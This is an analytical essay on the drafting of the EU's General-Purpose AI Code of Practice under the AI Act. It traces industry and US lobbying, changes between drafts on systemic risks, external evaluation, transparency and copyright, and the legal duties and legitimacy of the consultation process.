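Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta did not. Chatham House concludes that technology companies may complain about rules from Brussels but will mostly try to comply, which would suggest that much of the threat was bluff. Companies may also have signed because the Chairs had already softened the measures they disliked most, and the signatures are consistent with either explanation.

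#### Pressure from Washington

The US government also supported American companies. Vice-President JD Vance sharply criticised the EU's AI rules at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The same month, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that tax or fine American technology companies. The US Mission to the EU then wrote to the Commission to object to the Code, and the Commission confirmed in late April that it had received the letter. Citing Bloomberg, the campaigners say the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

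The EU did not grant the pause in 2025, and providers' duties began on 2 August as planned. The effect of the pressure on the Code is harder to judge. Newman reported that American pressure was part of the background to the delay, but that does not show that it changed any measure. Pressure also came from the heads of leading European companies, who asked in early July for a two-year halt to the implementation of the Act and the Code.

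#### Walking out

Civil society groups could also refuse to cooperate, but their refusal did the Commission much less harm. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process on 2 April 2025. It cited the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, complained that the draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) quotes him as saying "We have not been heard" and reports that he added that his organisation would not play the useful idiot.

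The press freedom group's departure brought bad publicity, but the drafting continued, and the Code did not need the group's signature to take effect. Other groups stayed for fear of making things worse. One anonymous representative told the campaigners that leaving risked an even weaker text, even though staying helped to legitimise the result.

Civil society's limited leverage came mostly from politicians who shared its concerns. In late March, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, and other negotiators of the law wrote to Virkkunen to protest against the third draft. Spain and several other governments called for a comprehensive revision, according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an article from a publishers' association that was itself lobbying for changes. The governments' objections had some formal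 weight because member states sit on the AI Board, which was to help assess the Code. But civil society groups could only ask these politicians to intervene, while a provider could decide for itself whether to sign.

### The closed final phase

After written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, most participants had no new text to respond to. According to STM, the AI Office nevertheless said it had missed the May deadline because it needed to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders".

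Some companies may have had those extra cycles. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a small number of leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and received exclusive access to the latest version of the Code. If they are right, this was a greater privilege than the earlier workshops, which the Commission had announced in advance and held alongside public drafts. A company with the new text could object to a particular sentence and propose a replacement, while everyone else had to guess what the Chairs were changing. But Nemitz and Oueslati made this claim in an opinion article, without naming the companies or explaining how they knew about the meetings.

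Other evidence supports part of their account. The workshop Kroet reported was for companies to discuss the final Code. A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) also lists a workshop for providers in the days around the closing event. Neither source shows that the companies received the full text or could still change it.

The wider Plenary heard about the final changes on 3 July, when the Chairs presented the most important ones at an online meeting. The next day, a group of organisations sent the Chairs a joint letter, published by the European Writers' Council (2025), objecting in particular to the deletion of provisions on public transparency. The Chairs had said that these provisions had no legal basis in the AI Act. The organisations replied that both the Act and the EU treaties provided one, and asked the Chairs to restore the provisions. The Commission published the Code six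 days later.

Some groups that liked the finished Code still objected to the process that produced it. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, had criticised the third draft. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the final version more balanced than the earlier ones, but criticises the "closed-doors process conducted with industry" and asks the Commission to run future updates differently. Because WITNESS had got some of what it wanted, its criticism of the process is harder to dismiss as disappointment with the result.

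## Whose comments changed the text?

Unequal access matters mainly if what the companies told the Chairs changed the text. The Commission published all three drafts, so anyone can compare them with each other and with the final Code. The comments are harder to trace because the survey responses are confidential. Outsiders have to rely on the few responses that organisations published, some lobby papers, and the reasons the Chairs gave.

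The Chairs explained their changes most fully in the second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024. After many of the commitments, they added a box describing what they had changed since the first draft and, in some cases, whose feedback had prompted it. They named providers in at least four of these boxes. In the opening statement to the third draft, published in March 2025, the Chairs said only that they had streamlined, clarified and simplified the text and added essential details. This makes it harder to tell whose feedback prompted the changes in that draft, which include some of the most disputed ones.

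The table follows four provisions from the first draft to the final Code.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | On the list, as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Moved to "other types of risk for potential consideration" | An example of a risk to consider, not on the mandatory list |
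| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the provider cannot rule out added risk or lacks expertise | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is similarly safe to an existing one or the provider finds no qualified evaluator |
| Publication of safety documents | Both documents, with redactions | Both documents "or similar documents" | "Information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks", where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |
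| Copyright checks on datasets from third parties | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | Due diligence, with sample checks if assurances fall short | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No such measure |

### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

The list of systemic risks determines what providers of the most capable models must look for. In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, the Chairs listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic. Five were cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the automation of AI research; and large-scale persuasion and manipulation. The sixth was "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". Under that draft, signatories "may" also identify other risks, such as large-scale surveillance.

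The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked the Chairs in its comments on this draft to drop both "large-scale" and "illegal" (CDT 2024). It feared that "large-scale" would lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom the right against discrimination is mainly meant to protect. It objected to "illegal" because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to this technology. The Chairs kept both words. In the second draft, they put "illegal" into the name of the risk and added a note that the category did not cover intentional misuse of a model.

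The second draft also created a lower tier of risks. Signatories had to include five listed risks in their assessments but only had to consider "additional risks" such as privacy infringements, surveillance and the spread of child sexual abuse material. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the second tier was optional for providers. Her description is fair, but the change was still a small gain for rights groups, because the wording in the first draft was only that signatories "may" identify such risks.

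Google and Microsoft wanted the Chairs to move discrimination to the lower tier. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw confidential papers the two companies had submitted to member states, and report that both companies made this request in identical wording.

In the third draft, the Chairs took discrimination off the mandatory list, as the companies had asked. A provider now had to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

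CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the Chairs' reason for the move. The Chairs acknowledged that the lower-tier risks were serious, but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection and online platform laws. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, but these apply to the finished product, not the model inside it. CDT replied that existing laws do not address the risks to fundamental rights that come from the models themselves, so there would be a gap unless the Code included specific protections.

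Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, of their "great concern". Civil society groups also wrote to her. They protested that the third draft made it voluntary to take measures against violations of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and breaches of privacy, and that it left companies that build products on the models to assess these risks.

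The final Code restored part of what they wanted. Every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, but the provider must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks. This includes considering five broad types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The Code gives non-discrimination and privacy as examples of these rights. The provider can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

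### Does the match prove influence?

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Google and Microsoft "got their way". That correctly describes the third draft, but showing that the companies influenced the Chairs would require evidence that the Chairs would have written something else if the companies had said nothing.

The investigators take the identical wording from Google and Microsoft as a sign that the two competitors coordinated their positions on minute details. They may be right, but both companies could also have copied a sentence from a trade association. In either case, the shared wording doesn't show whether the companies influenced the Chairs. Identical wording in a lobby paper and the next draft would be much stronger evidence of influence, and the investigators do not claim to have found any on this point.

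The two papers were also addressed to governments. The request could have reached the Chairs through the member states, whose representatives they met on the AI Board. The companies could also have repeated it in their survey responses or at a provider workshop. Each route is plausible, but none is documented.

Another explanation is the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. A bank can discriminate with a simple scoring formula, so the Chairs could reasonably have decided that discrimination is not specific to advanced models. The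 third draft's two conditions for lower-tier risks, that they be reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities, also closely follow the wording of this definition, which could explain them without the influence of a lobby paper.

The definition does not settle the matter, however, because it mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. The Chairs themselves pointed out in the second draft that one model could transfer discriminatory patterns to many products, which fits the requirement that the risk can spread at scale. CDT also cited research suggesting that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of an American dialect, even though they understand the dialect better. If that is right, some discrimination does grow with capability.

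The bigger problem with this explanation is the timing. The definition did not change between December, when the Chairs listed discrimination, and March, when they removed it. In the second draft they also published their criteria for choosing the listed risks. The first was that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, so they evidently thought then that discrimination met it.

The Chairs changed their minds over the winter, and lobbying by the companies is an obvious possible reason. The AI Office may also have influenced them. In a note in the second draft, it warned that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign the Code, and that the list of risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead. Its legal advice to the Chairs may have favoured a shorter list. Objections from people with no connection to Google or Microsoft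 may also have persuaded them.

The same caution applies to civil society's success in the final text. Providers must now consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. All five types of risk come from the definition in Article 3(65). The Chairs may have been responding to the members of Parliament, or they may have gone back to the definition. If Google succeeded only because the Chairs were following the Act, the same may be true of civil society.

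A match between a request and a change to the text is good evidence of influence if the request came first, the drafters had no other obvious reason for the change, and they cited the request when explaining it. For discrimination, only the first condition is clearly met. The evidence is consistent with successful lobbying but does not prove it.

### External evaluation before release

The Chairs did say whose objections about outside testing they were answering. The first draft would have had signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The Chairs also asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

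According to the second draft, some respondents wanted stricter requirements and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that still few organisations could do the work, that the measure might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could lead to models needing outside approval before release. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing.

As a compromise, the Chairs required outside assessment only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment, as long as it explained this in the Model Report. A provider that did use outside assessors could disagree with their conclusions if it recorded the disagreement there.

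The Chairs wrote that they made these changes to address concerns on both sides, and that the result was consistent with their reading of Recital 114 of the Act. Their explanation is better evidence of influence than a comparison of wording, because they connected the objection to the change. Supporters of outside testing also gained from the new text, which required assessors to be independent and experienced, and required providers to give them enough access, time and information. But the Chairs said all stakeholders had asked for more detail about assessors, so that addition cannot be credited to either side alone.

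Industry continued to object in early 2025. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the second draft's mandatory third-party assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose companies' intellectual property and would create bottlenecks.

This time the Chairs did not make the change sought in the industry paper. In the third draft, published by the European Commission, signatories commit to "obtaining independent external systemic risk assessments" before release unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe". This made outside assessment the default, though the practical difference from the second draft may be small, since both versions exempted models that add little risk.

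The final Code kept this structure but narrowed what outside experts must do, from assessing systemic risk more generally in the third draft to evaluating models. An evaluator might therefore test whether a model can find flaws in banking software, while the provider alone judges whether its safeguards make that risk acceptable.

The Chairs noted that few respondents had objected to the first draft's measure on testing models after release, and they expanded it in the second draft. They added a "safe harbour", under which a provider would promise not to take legal action against researchers who tested its model in good faith and followed the agreed rules.

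### Publication of safety documents

Industry influence is clearest in the rules on what the public can read. Under the first draft, signatories would have published their Safety and Security Framework and their report on each model. They could have redacted information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

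In the second draft, the Chairs let companies publish "similar documents" in place of Model Reports, such as the model cards or system cards that developers often release with a new model. They said they had revised the commitment after providers complained that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the Act. A Model Report has to explain the reasoning behind the decision to release the model, whereas developers largely decide what goes into a system card.

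The Chairs also described the redaction of sensitive commercial information as a concession to providers, although the first draft had already allowed it in almost the same words. The Chairs' explanations are the best evidence available, but this one overstates how much providers changed the text.

Two other revisions affected what the AI Office would receive:

- The first draft required the report sent to the AI Office to be the same one that the company used for its own decisions. Some respondents said this was onerous and might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The Chairs removed the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind the release decision instead.
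- The first draft had companies send the report before releasing a model. Providers worried that this implied a need for approval, so the Chairs made the report due by the time of release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier.

The industry paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called for further cuts to the public transparency requirements. It described them as excessive, claimed that they created security risks, and repeated that they went beyond the Act. In the third draft, the Chairs replaced the commitment to publish particular documents with one to publish relevant "information" only where this was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks effectively.

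By the closing Plenary in July, the Chairs were themselves using the legal argument to defend deleting provisions on public transparency. The final Code still commits signatories to publish summaries of both documents where necessary, so either the Chairs restored something in the last week or they had deleted other provisions.

In November 2024, the Chairs proposed full publication of providers' safety documents. They first weakened the proposal after providers objected, and they cited the objection. Later versions stayed well short of the original proposal. The Chairs had a respectable legal reason for the change, since Article 55 of the Act does not require publication, but that was equally true when they made the proposal.

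### Copyright checks on training data

BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the Code in a document sent to the Swedish government. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was nothing compared to its resistance on copyright.

One dispute was about datasets that a provider obtains from someone else. In the first draft, the provider would carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract. The second draft specified that this meant seeking assurances that the data complied with copyright law and checking whether they were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, the provider would assess the dataset, partly by analysing random samples.

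Google and Microsoft complained in their lobby papers that the copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would reverse the burden of proof. The unsigned industry paper recommended limiting due diligence to "reasonable efforts". In the third draft, the Chairs asked signatories to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about certain datasets.

The phrase "reasonable efforts" is poor evidence that the industry paper influenced the third draft. It is a stock legal phrase, and the second draft had already used "reasonable and proportionate efforts" three times in the same measure. The change in substance is better evidence, because a duty to examine the data became a duty to gather information about it, as the companies wanted. The opening statement to the third draft contains no specific reason for this change.

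Corporate Europe Observatory overstates another of the copyright changes. It contrasts the second draft's ban on "copyright-infringing uses" of a model with the third draft's "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. But the second draft covered output in a separate measure, which required only "best efforts" to stop models from reproducing protected works. It is fairer to compare the two output measures, and the change from best efforts to reasonable efforts is a smaller step down. Signatories to the final Code must still prohibit infringing uses in their terms.

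The final Code dropped the measure on third-party datasets. Copyright law still applies to a provider that buys a dataset, but the provider no longer promises under the Code to check where the data came from. Authors were already unhappy with the third draft. Nina George of the European Writers' Council argued that without a list of the individual works used in training, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether companies had respected their refusals.

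### Whistleblowers and performance indicators

The Chairs weakened some parts of the Code between drafts but strengthened others, including protection for whistleblowers. The first draft promised reporting channels and protection only in general terms, and would have told employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints. After "a variety of stakeholders" asked for more, the Chairs wrote the main duties of the EU's whistleblowing directive into the second draft. Companies with more than 50 employees would have to provide confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months.

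The third draft replaced this with a shorter commitment not to retaliate against any worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. It left out the details about internal channels but covered more kinds of reports. Through Article 87 of the Act, the directive protects people who report infringements of the Act. The new wording also covered an engineer who has good reason to think a model is dangerous but can't point to a rule her employer has broken.

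The third draft made protection from retaliation a separate commitment, while the final Code lists it only among the examples of what indicates a healthy risk culture in a company. Those who wanted whistleblower protection in the Code therefore got it, but in a weaker position. The EU whistleblower directive applies regardless of what the Code says.

In the third draft, the Chairs also removed all of the second draft's performance indicators, some of which were numerical. One had measured whether outside testers received access to a released model within 30 days of asking. The industry paper had complained that the indicators created perverse incentives, and said they should set goals without prescribing how companies reach them. The Chairs told participants not to expect any indicators in the final version, and said that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

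The Chairs went further than the paper had asked, so the deletion may not be simply another win for industry. ACT, the trade group for app developers, had even proposed its own indicator in the first round. The Chairs said that a general aim of the third draft was to make the Code shorter and simpler, which probably explains at least part of the deletion.

### How each side judged the result

Meta's opinion hardly changed between drafts. In a confidential paper on the second draft, it complained of "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU. It still refused to sign in July, although the Chairs had by then cut back both the publication rule and the copyright checks. Meta's opinion is therefore a poor measure of how much industry had gained.

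Google was more positive. When it announced that it would sign the Code, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the earlier text. He still feared that the Act and the Code would slow AI development in Europe.

Rightsholders were the most disappointed. A broad coalition of their organisations called the outcome a missed opportunity to protect intellectual property. Human rights groups had more reason to be satisfied with the final text than with the third draft in March. CDT had said that the third draft fell short on fundamental rights, while WITNESS found the final text more balanced.

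### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to measure influence across all the comments. The public examples are not a fair sample, because campaigners who obtain a lobby paper have more reason to publicise the requests that succeeded than the ones that failed. It helps to look at everything a paper asked for. The unsigned industry paper, for instance, did well on publication, copyright checks and indicators, but failed to remove mandatory outside assessment. One paper cannot show how industry did overall, and no comparable tally exists for civil society.

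The AI Office already has data that would allow a much better study. If it published the average ratings from the survey on the first draft, broken down by measure and respondent group, researchers could check whether the Chairs tended to weaken measures that providers disliked, even where civil society wanted to keep them. They would still need the minutes of the provider workshops to find out what companies asked for in person.

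## What did the drafters owe to those who commented?

The law doesn't require the AI Office to publish the survey ratings, and it gave participants few rights over how the Chairs treated their comments. The AI Office promised more than the law required. It kept its promise to consult on all three drafts, but participants learned little about what others had said or why the Chairs had disagreed with them. The only right they could clearly enforce in court was access to documents, which every EU resident has, whether or not they commented.

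| Possible duty | In law | In the AI Office's promises | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To consult | Yes, in general terms | Comments on every draft | Three rounds of comments, none on the final wording |
| To publish submissions | No, but anyone in the EU can request them | Consultation answers "may" become public; survey answers stay confidential | No sign of general publication |
| To publish minutes of the provider workshops | No | Minutes for all Plenary participants | No sign that participants received them |
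| To answer the main objections | No | No explicit promise | Partly, mostly in the second draft |
| To give reasons | Only for the Commission's own acts | No explicit promise | The Commission explained why it found the Code adequate |
| To face review by a court | Only for the Commission's own acts, with limits | None | No known case |

### The duty to consult

The AI Act contains almost no rules on how to draft a code. Article 56(3) lets providers "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society may only "support the process". This gives providers a more direct role in the drafting, but neither group has a right to take part, because the AI Office is free not to invite anyone. Recital 116 adds only that the AI Office "could, where appropriate" consult civil society.

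If the AI Office had written the Code with ten companies and no charities, the charities would have struggled to show that it had broken any provision of the Act. The legal scholar Martin Ebers writes in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the AI Office first planned to draft the Code behind closed doors, and opened the process after criticism.

Article 56(4) is more demanding. It calls for "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", but this applies to the finished code rather than the drafting process. MediaLaws quotes the article as calling for "involvement of all interested parties", a phrase that does not appear in it. The difference matters because a drafter can take account of people's interests without consulting them.

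The Commission read the provision this way when it found the Code adequate. According to MediaLaws, it cited features of the text, such as documentation duties that vary with the provider's size, and not how the Chairs had treated participants. MediaLaws complains, correctly, that the Commission "largely sidesteps" the procedural problems, but Article 56 gave the Commission hardly any procedural rules to check.

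The broader duty comes from Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the EU institutions to let citizens and representative associations make their views known in all areas of EU action, and to maintain an open, transparent and regular dialogue with civil society. The Commission must also carry out "broad consultations with parties concerned". Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, it probably could not avoid these duties by having outsiders write the text. But the Treaty does not specify how long a consultation must last or what officials must do with the answers. The AI Office received 427 submissions before the drafting and held three rounds of comments during it, which was almost certainly enough to meet these duties.

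Participants had less room to comment on safety than on copyright. The European AI Office's survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), allowed up to 2,000 characters per answer on the transparency and copyright measures, but only 500, or about 80 words, on the list of systemic risks and on risk assessment. A biosecurity expert therefore had a quarter of the space a copyright lawyer had to explain what was wrong with a measure.

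### The Commission's own consultation standards

The Commission has had minimum standards for consultation since 2002, and its 2021 Better Regulation guidelines build on them. Under these rules, officials should allow enough time, publish the contributions, and report what they heard and how they used it. A full public consultation normally lasts 12 weeks. The AI Office's consultation lasted seven weeks, including an extension from 10 to 18 September. Participants then had 14 to 27 days to comment on each draft.

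It is doubtful that the AI Office broke these standards, because they are internal guidance, not law, and the Commission wrote them mainly for its own proposals, implementing acts and evaluations. It is reasonable to apply them to the summer 2024 consultation, which the AI Office ran itself. But the Chairs wrote the three drafts, and the guidelines do not clearly apply to a text that the Commission neither wrote nor adopted as its own.

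Appointing independent experts therefore put participants at a disadvantage. If officials had put the same rules into an implementing act, the Commission would normally have published the finished draft for four weeks of public comment. Participants in the Code had no such opportunity after the third draft.

#### A neighbouring consultation

In late 2024 the AI Office also consulted on the definition of an AI system and on the practices the Act prohibits, such as social scoring. This time the Commission published a full report on the answers, CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which covers all 88 questions. The 72 German respondents made up 18.8% of the total, which implies about 383 respondents, roughly as many as commented on each of the first two drafts of the Code.

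According to the report, industry organisations and companies that provide or use AI systems made up 47.2% of respondents, civil society organisations 14.1% and ordinary citizens 5.74%. CEPS warns that the results may not fully represent those most affected by AI. The balance may have been similar in the drafting of the Code, where the European Partnership for Democracy, an advocacy network, puts civil society at 11% of participants and industry at nearly half.

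The AI Office had promised something similar for the Code. In the consultation form, copied in Communia's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the Office wrote that it "will publish a summary of the results", based on aggregated data. It presented first results at the kick-off Plenary, but no analysis as detailed as the CEPS report appears to have followed. CEPS was also one of the three contractors supporting the Code, so a lack of analysts is unlikely to have been the reason.

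The CEPS report is a limited model. It covers what respondents wanted but not why the Commission accepted or rejected it, and it came out after the Commission had issued its guidance on both subjects. Tom Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, describes the feedback in *What do stakeholders think about the EU AI Act* as useful for improving that guidance later. Even so, anyone who disliked the guidance could compare it with what respondents had asked for.

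### Answering objections and giving reasons

In the United States, a federal agency that makes binding rules after public comment must respond to the significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency does not. EU law has no general equivalent. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state reasons for their legal acts, but not to answer each argument made beforehand. The Chairs were not an institution and the Code is not a legal act, so even this duty did not apply to them.

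The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* promised that the final Code would reflect submissions "as far as possible", and the AI Office repeated the promise in the survey on the first draft. The promise was too loose to settle what the drafters owed commenters. Many submissions contradicted each other, so the Chairs could reject any of them and still claim to have gone as far as possible. Participants could not test that claim without knowing the Chairs' reasons.

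The Chairs wrote the second draft in only three weeks and still gave many of their reasons in its explanatory boxes, so lack of time does not explain why they gave so few reasons for later changes. They could not reasonably have answered 1,600 responses one by one, but they could have grouped the main objections and answered each group in a few lines, as they had in the boxes. In the third draft, they told participants that they would improve the text further "based on stakeholder feedback". They then explained the most important final changes orally at the closing Plenary, a week before the final Code was published.

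The drafters cannot easily add to the record now. All thirteen signed confidentiality declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Protecting what a company said in confidence makes sense, but the declarations are broad enough to cover the Chairs' own reasons for deleting a measure as well.

Alexander Peukert, co-chair for the copyright rules, was nevertheless more open. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* gives the date, place, participants and subject of the meetings he held in that role, including a conference talk in Munich on 8 November 2024. The AI Office apparently never circulated the minutes it had promised from the provider workshops, although the European Commission claimed on its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page that the AI Office "guarantees" all participants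 access to the information.

### Robert Gorwa's request for the submissions

Outsiders who wanted to see the submissions could request them under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. It gives every EU citizen, and anyone who lives or has a registered office in the EU, a right of access to documents that the Commission, the Parliament or the Council holds, including those received from others. Applicants do not have to give a reason.

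The Commission must reply within 15 working days of registering a request. In exceptional cases it can take another 15 if it tells the applicant in advance and gives detailed reasons. It can withhold a document, or part of one, for reasons listed in the Regulation. For instance, it can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. An applicant who gets a refusal, or no answer, can ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to court or the Ombudsman.

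On 8 January 2025, Robert Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, used this law to request everything that respondents had submitted to the 2024 consultation, whether by online form, email or post. The correspondence is public on AsktheEU under the title *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*.

The first deadline was 29 January. The Commission extended it on 30 January, after it had expired, although the Regulation requires advance notice. It explained that it needed to consult different departments. On 19 February, the day the new deadline expired, it wrote that the reply was "about to come".

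The Commission evidently brought up the amount of work involved in its next message, because Gorwa replied by proposing what he called a "fair solution", the Regulation's term for a compromise over very large requests. He offered to accept only the 22 documents from providers of general-purpose models, about 5% of the 427 submissions.

He also argued that the Commission did not need to ask those companies for permission, because all respondents had agreed that their contributions "may be made publicly available". The copy of the form that Communia published supports him, since organisations could hide the name of the person who filled it in but not the contribution itself. The AI Office had also warned respondents not to include confidential information. If a company had included some anyway, the Commission could have redacted it.

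Gorwa had to write twice more, the second time to point out that the answer was "long overdue". The Commission eventually sent him a message with five attachments and later another with 14. AsktheEU still lists the outcome as unknown and asks Gorwa to report whether the latest reply contained the information. The 19 attachments probably include cover letters, and they could contain all 22 documents only if some files combine several. It is therefore not publicly known how much the Commission released.

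Even a reply on time would have been of little use to most participants, because the basic time limit is 15 working days, or three weeks, and the comment period on the first draft lasted only two weeks. But Gorwa requested the providers' submissions early enough that he could have read them before the third draft came out on 11 March, had the Commission met even the extended deadline. He could then have used the last round of comments to point out where the Chairs had followed those submissions.

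From the start, the AI Office had reserved the right to publish these documents, so it could have put them online in the autumn of 2024 without anyone having to file a request.

The survey responses on the drafts are harder to obtain because the AI Office had promised to keep them confidential. But a confidentiality agreement is not one of the Regulation's grounds for refusal, so the Commission would still have to show that disclosure would cause a specific harm. It would have to show the same for a Model Report, where the commercial stakes are higher. The Regulation covers only documents that an institution holds, so it would not cover notes that a Chair kept at home.

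### Could a court review the Code?

The EU courts can annul acts of the EU institutions but not those of private individuals such as the Chairs, so nobody could ask them to annul the Code when the Chairs delivered it. The Commission's finding that the Code was adequate is an act of an institution, but the Commission issued it as an opinion, and the Treaty excludes opinions from this kind of challenge.

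A civil society group could have argued that the opinion had legal effects in substance, because it allowed signatories to rely on the Code. The group would also have had to sue within about two months and show that the opinion directly concerned it, a test that campaign groups usually fail.

Companies have better ways to challenge the Code. A provider fined by the Commission can challenge the fine by arguing that the Commission enforced a duty that appears in the Code but not in the Act. National courts can also ask the Court of Justice about non-binding EU texts. In 2021, in a case brought by a federation of banks, the Court reviewed European Banking Authority guidelines this way, although it held that nobody could have challenged them directly.

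A group that thinks the Chairs ignored its comments can complain to the Ombudsman, who can criticise the AI Office for breaking a promise but cannot order it to comply.

### The dispute over legitimacy

Scholars disagree about whether this was an acceptable way to make rules. Part of the disagreement is about what kind of rules they are. In self-regulation, companies write their own rules and apply them voluntarily. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), which traces the EU's use of self-regulation, includes codes of conduct and voluntary agreements in this category. In co-regulation, a law sets general duties, and private parties or experts work out the details under a public authority's supervision.

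*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses the Code under self-regulation, because industry did much to shape it and providers keep considerable discretion in applying it. Co-regulation is the better description, because the Act provides for the Code, a public office organised the drafting, and the Commission decides whether a signatory's adherence is good enough. The label matters because a public authority that has others write rules for it can fairly be asked how they did so, whereas companies owe the public no particular procedure when they write rules for themselves.

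#### The case for the process

Defenders of the process point out that the Act is vague. Providers' duties were to begin in August 2025, and European standards bodies could not have worked out the details by then. Six days after the Code was published, the legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola called it a necessary step towards making the Act effective and a possible benchmark even for companies that do not sign (*The GPAI Code of Practice*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). Chatham House goes further, describing the process as a "playbook for democratically making decisions about AI".

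The other part of the defence is the Chairs' expertise. Few officials or members of parliament could have written rules on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and several of the Chairs had worked on such questions for years. Unlike the committees that write European standards, the Chairs did not need consensus, so no company could veto a measure, but the Chairs could also adopt rules that most participants opposed.

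#### The case against it

Ebers makes the most developed legal argument against the drafting process. The Court of Justice treats harmonised standards, which private bodies write, as "part of EU law" because of their legal effects. Ebers expected the Code to have similar effects and concluded that its drafting had to satisfy the rule of law. Standards bodies follow procedural rules set by a regulation, but the Chairs had only Article 56. He thought the process therefore lacked structured rules, transparency and democratic safeguards.

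He also argued that the Chairs had gone beyond the Act. The third draft required outside risk assessments before release, a requirement he could not find in Article 55 or Recital 114. Since a code exists to clarify duties rather than create them, he saw the requirement as a way to change the law without the legislature.

Events have undermined part of the argument Ebers made in April 2025. He assumed that the European Commission would approve the Code by implementing act and that signatories would then have a presumption of conformity. Neither happened, and the amended Act no longer allows such approval. He was also wrong to claim that the Parliament had no input. The Commission's timeline shows that the Parliament invited the Chairs on 11 December 2024, a day after they had reported to the AI Board.

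The rest of Ebers's argument still holds because it depends on what the Code does in practice. He predicted that the Code would shape how the Commission enforces the Act even if providers were free to comply in other ways. The Commission's promises to signatories and its advice to other providers support this prediction. A provider that skips outside evaluation does not break the law, but it will have to explain itself to the AI Office.

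Other critics object to who wrote the rules. *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (Bryson, 2025) reports a concern that "regulatory amateurs", many with present or past ties to hostile companies, were bypassing the EU's legitimate procedures. The claim about present ties needs evidence, given the selection rules on independence. The Chairs' declarations of interests could help settle it, but the AI Office did not promise to publish them.

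It is also hard to say who is accountable for the text. The Chairs wrote it, providers chose whether to sign it, and the Commission and the AI Board judged it adequate. The AI Office announced in the call that one chair would coordinate all the groups, but it never appointed that chair. If a charity objects to a measure, the Commission, which did not write it, can therefore refer the charity to the Chairs, who have finished their work and may not discuss it.

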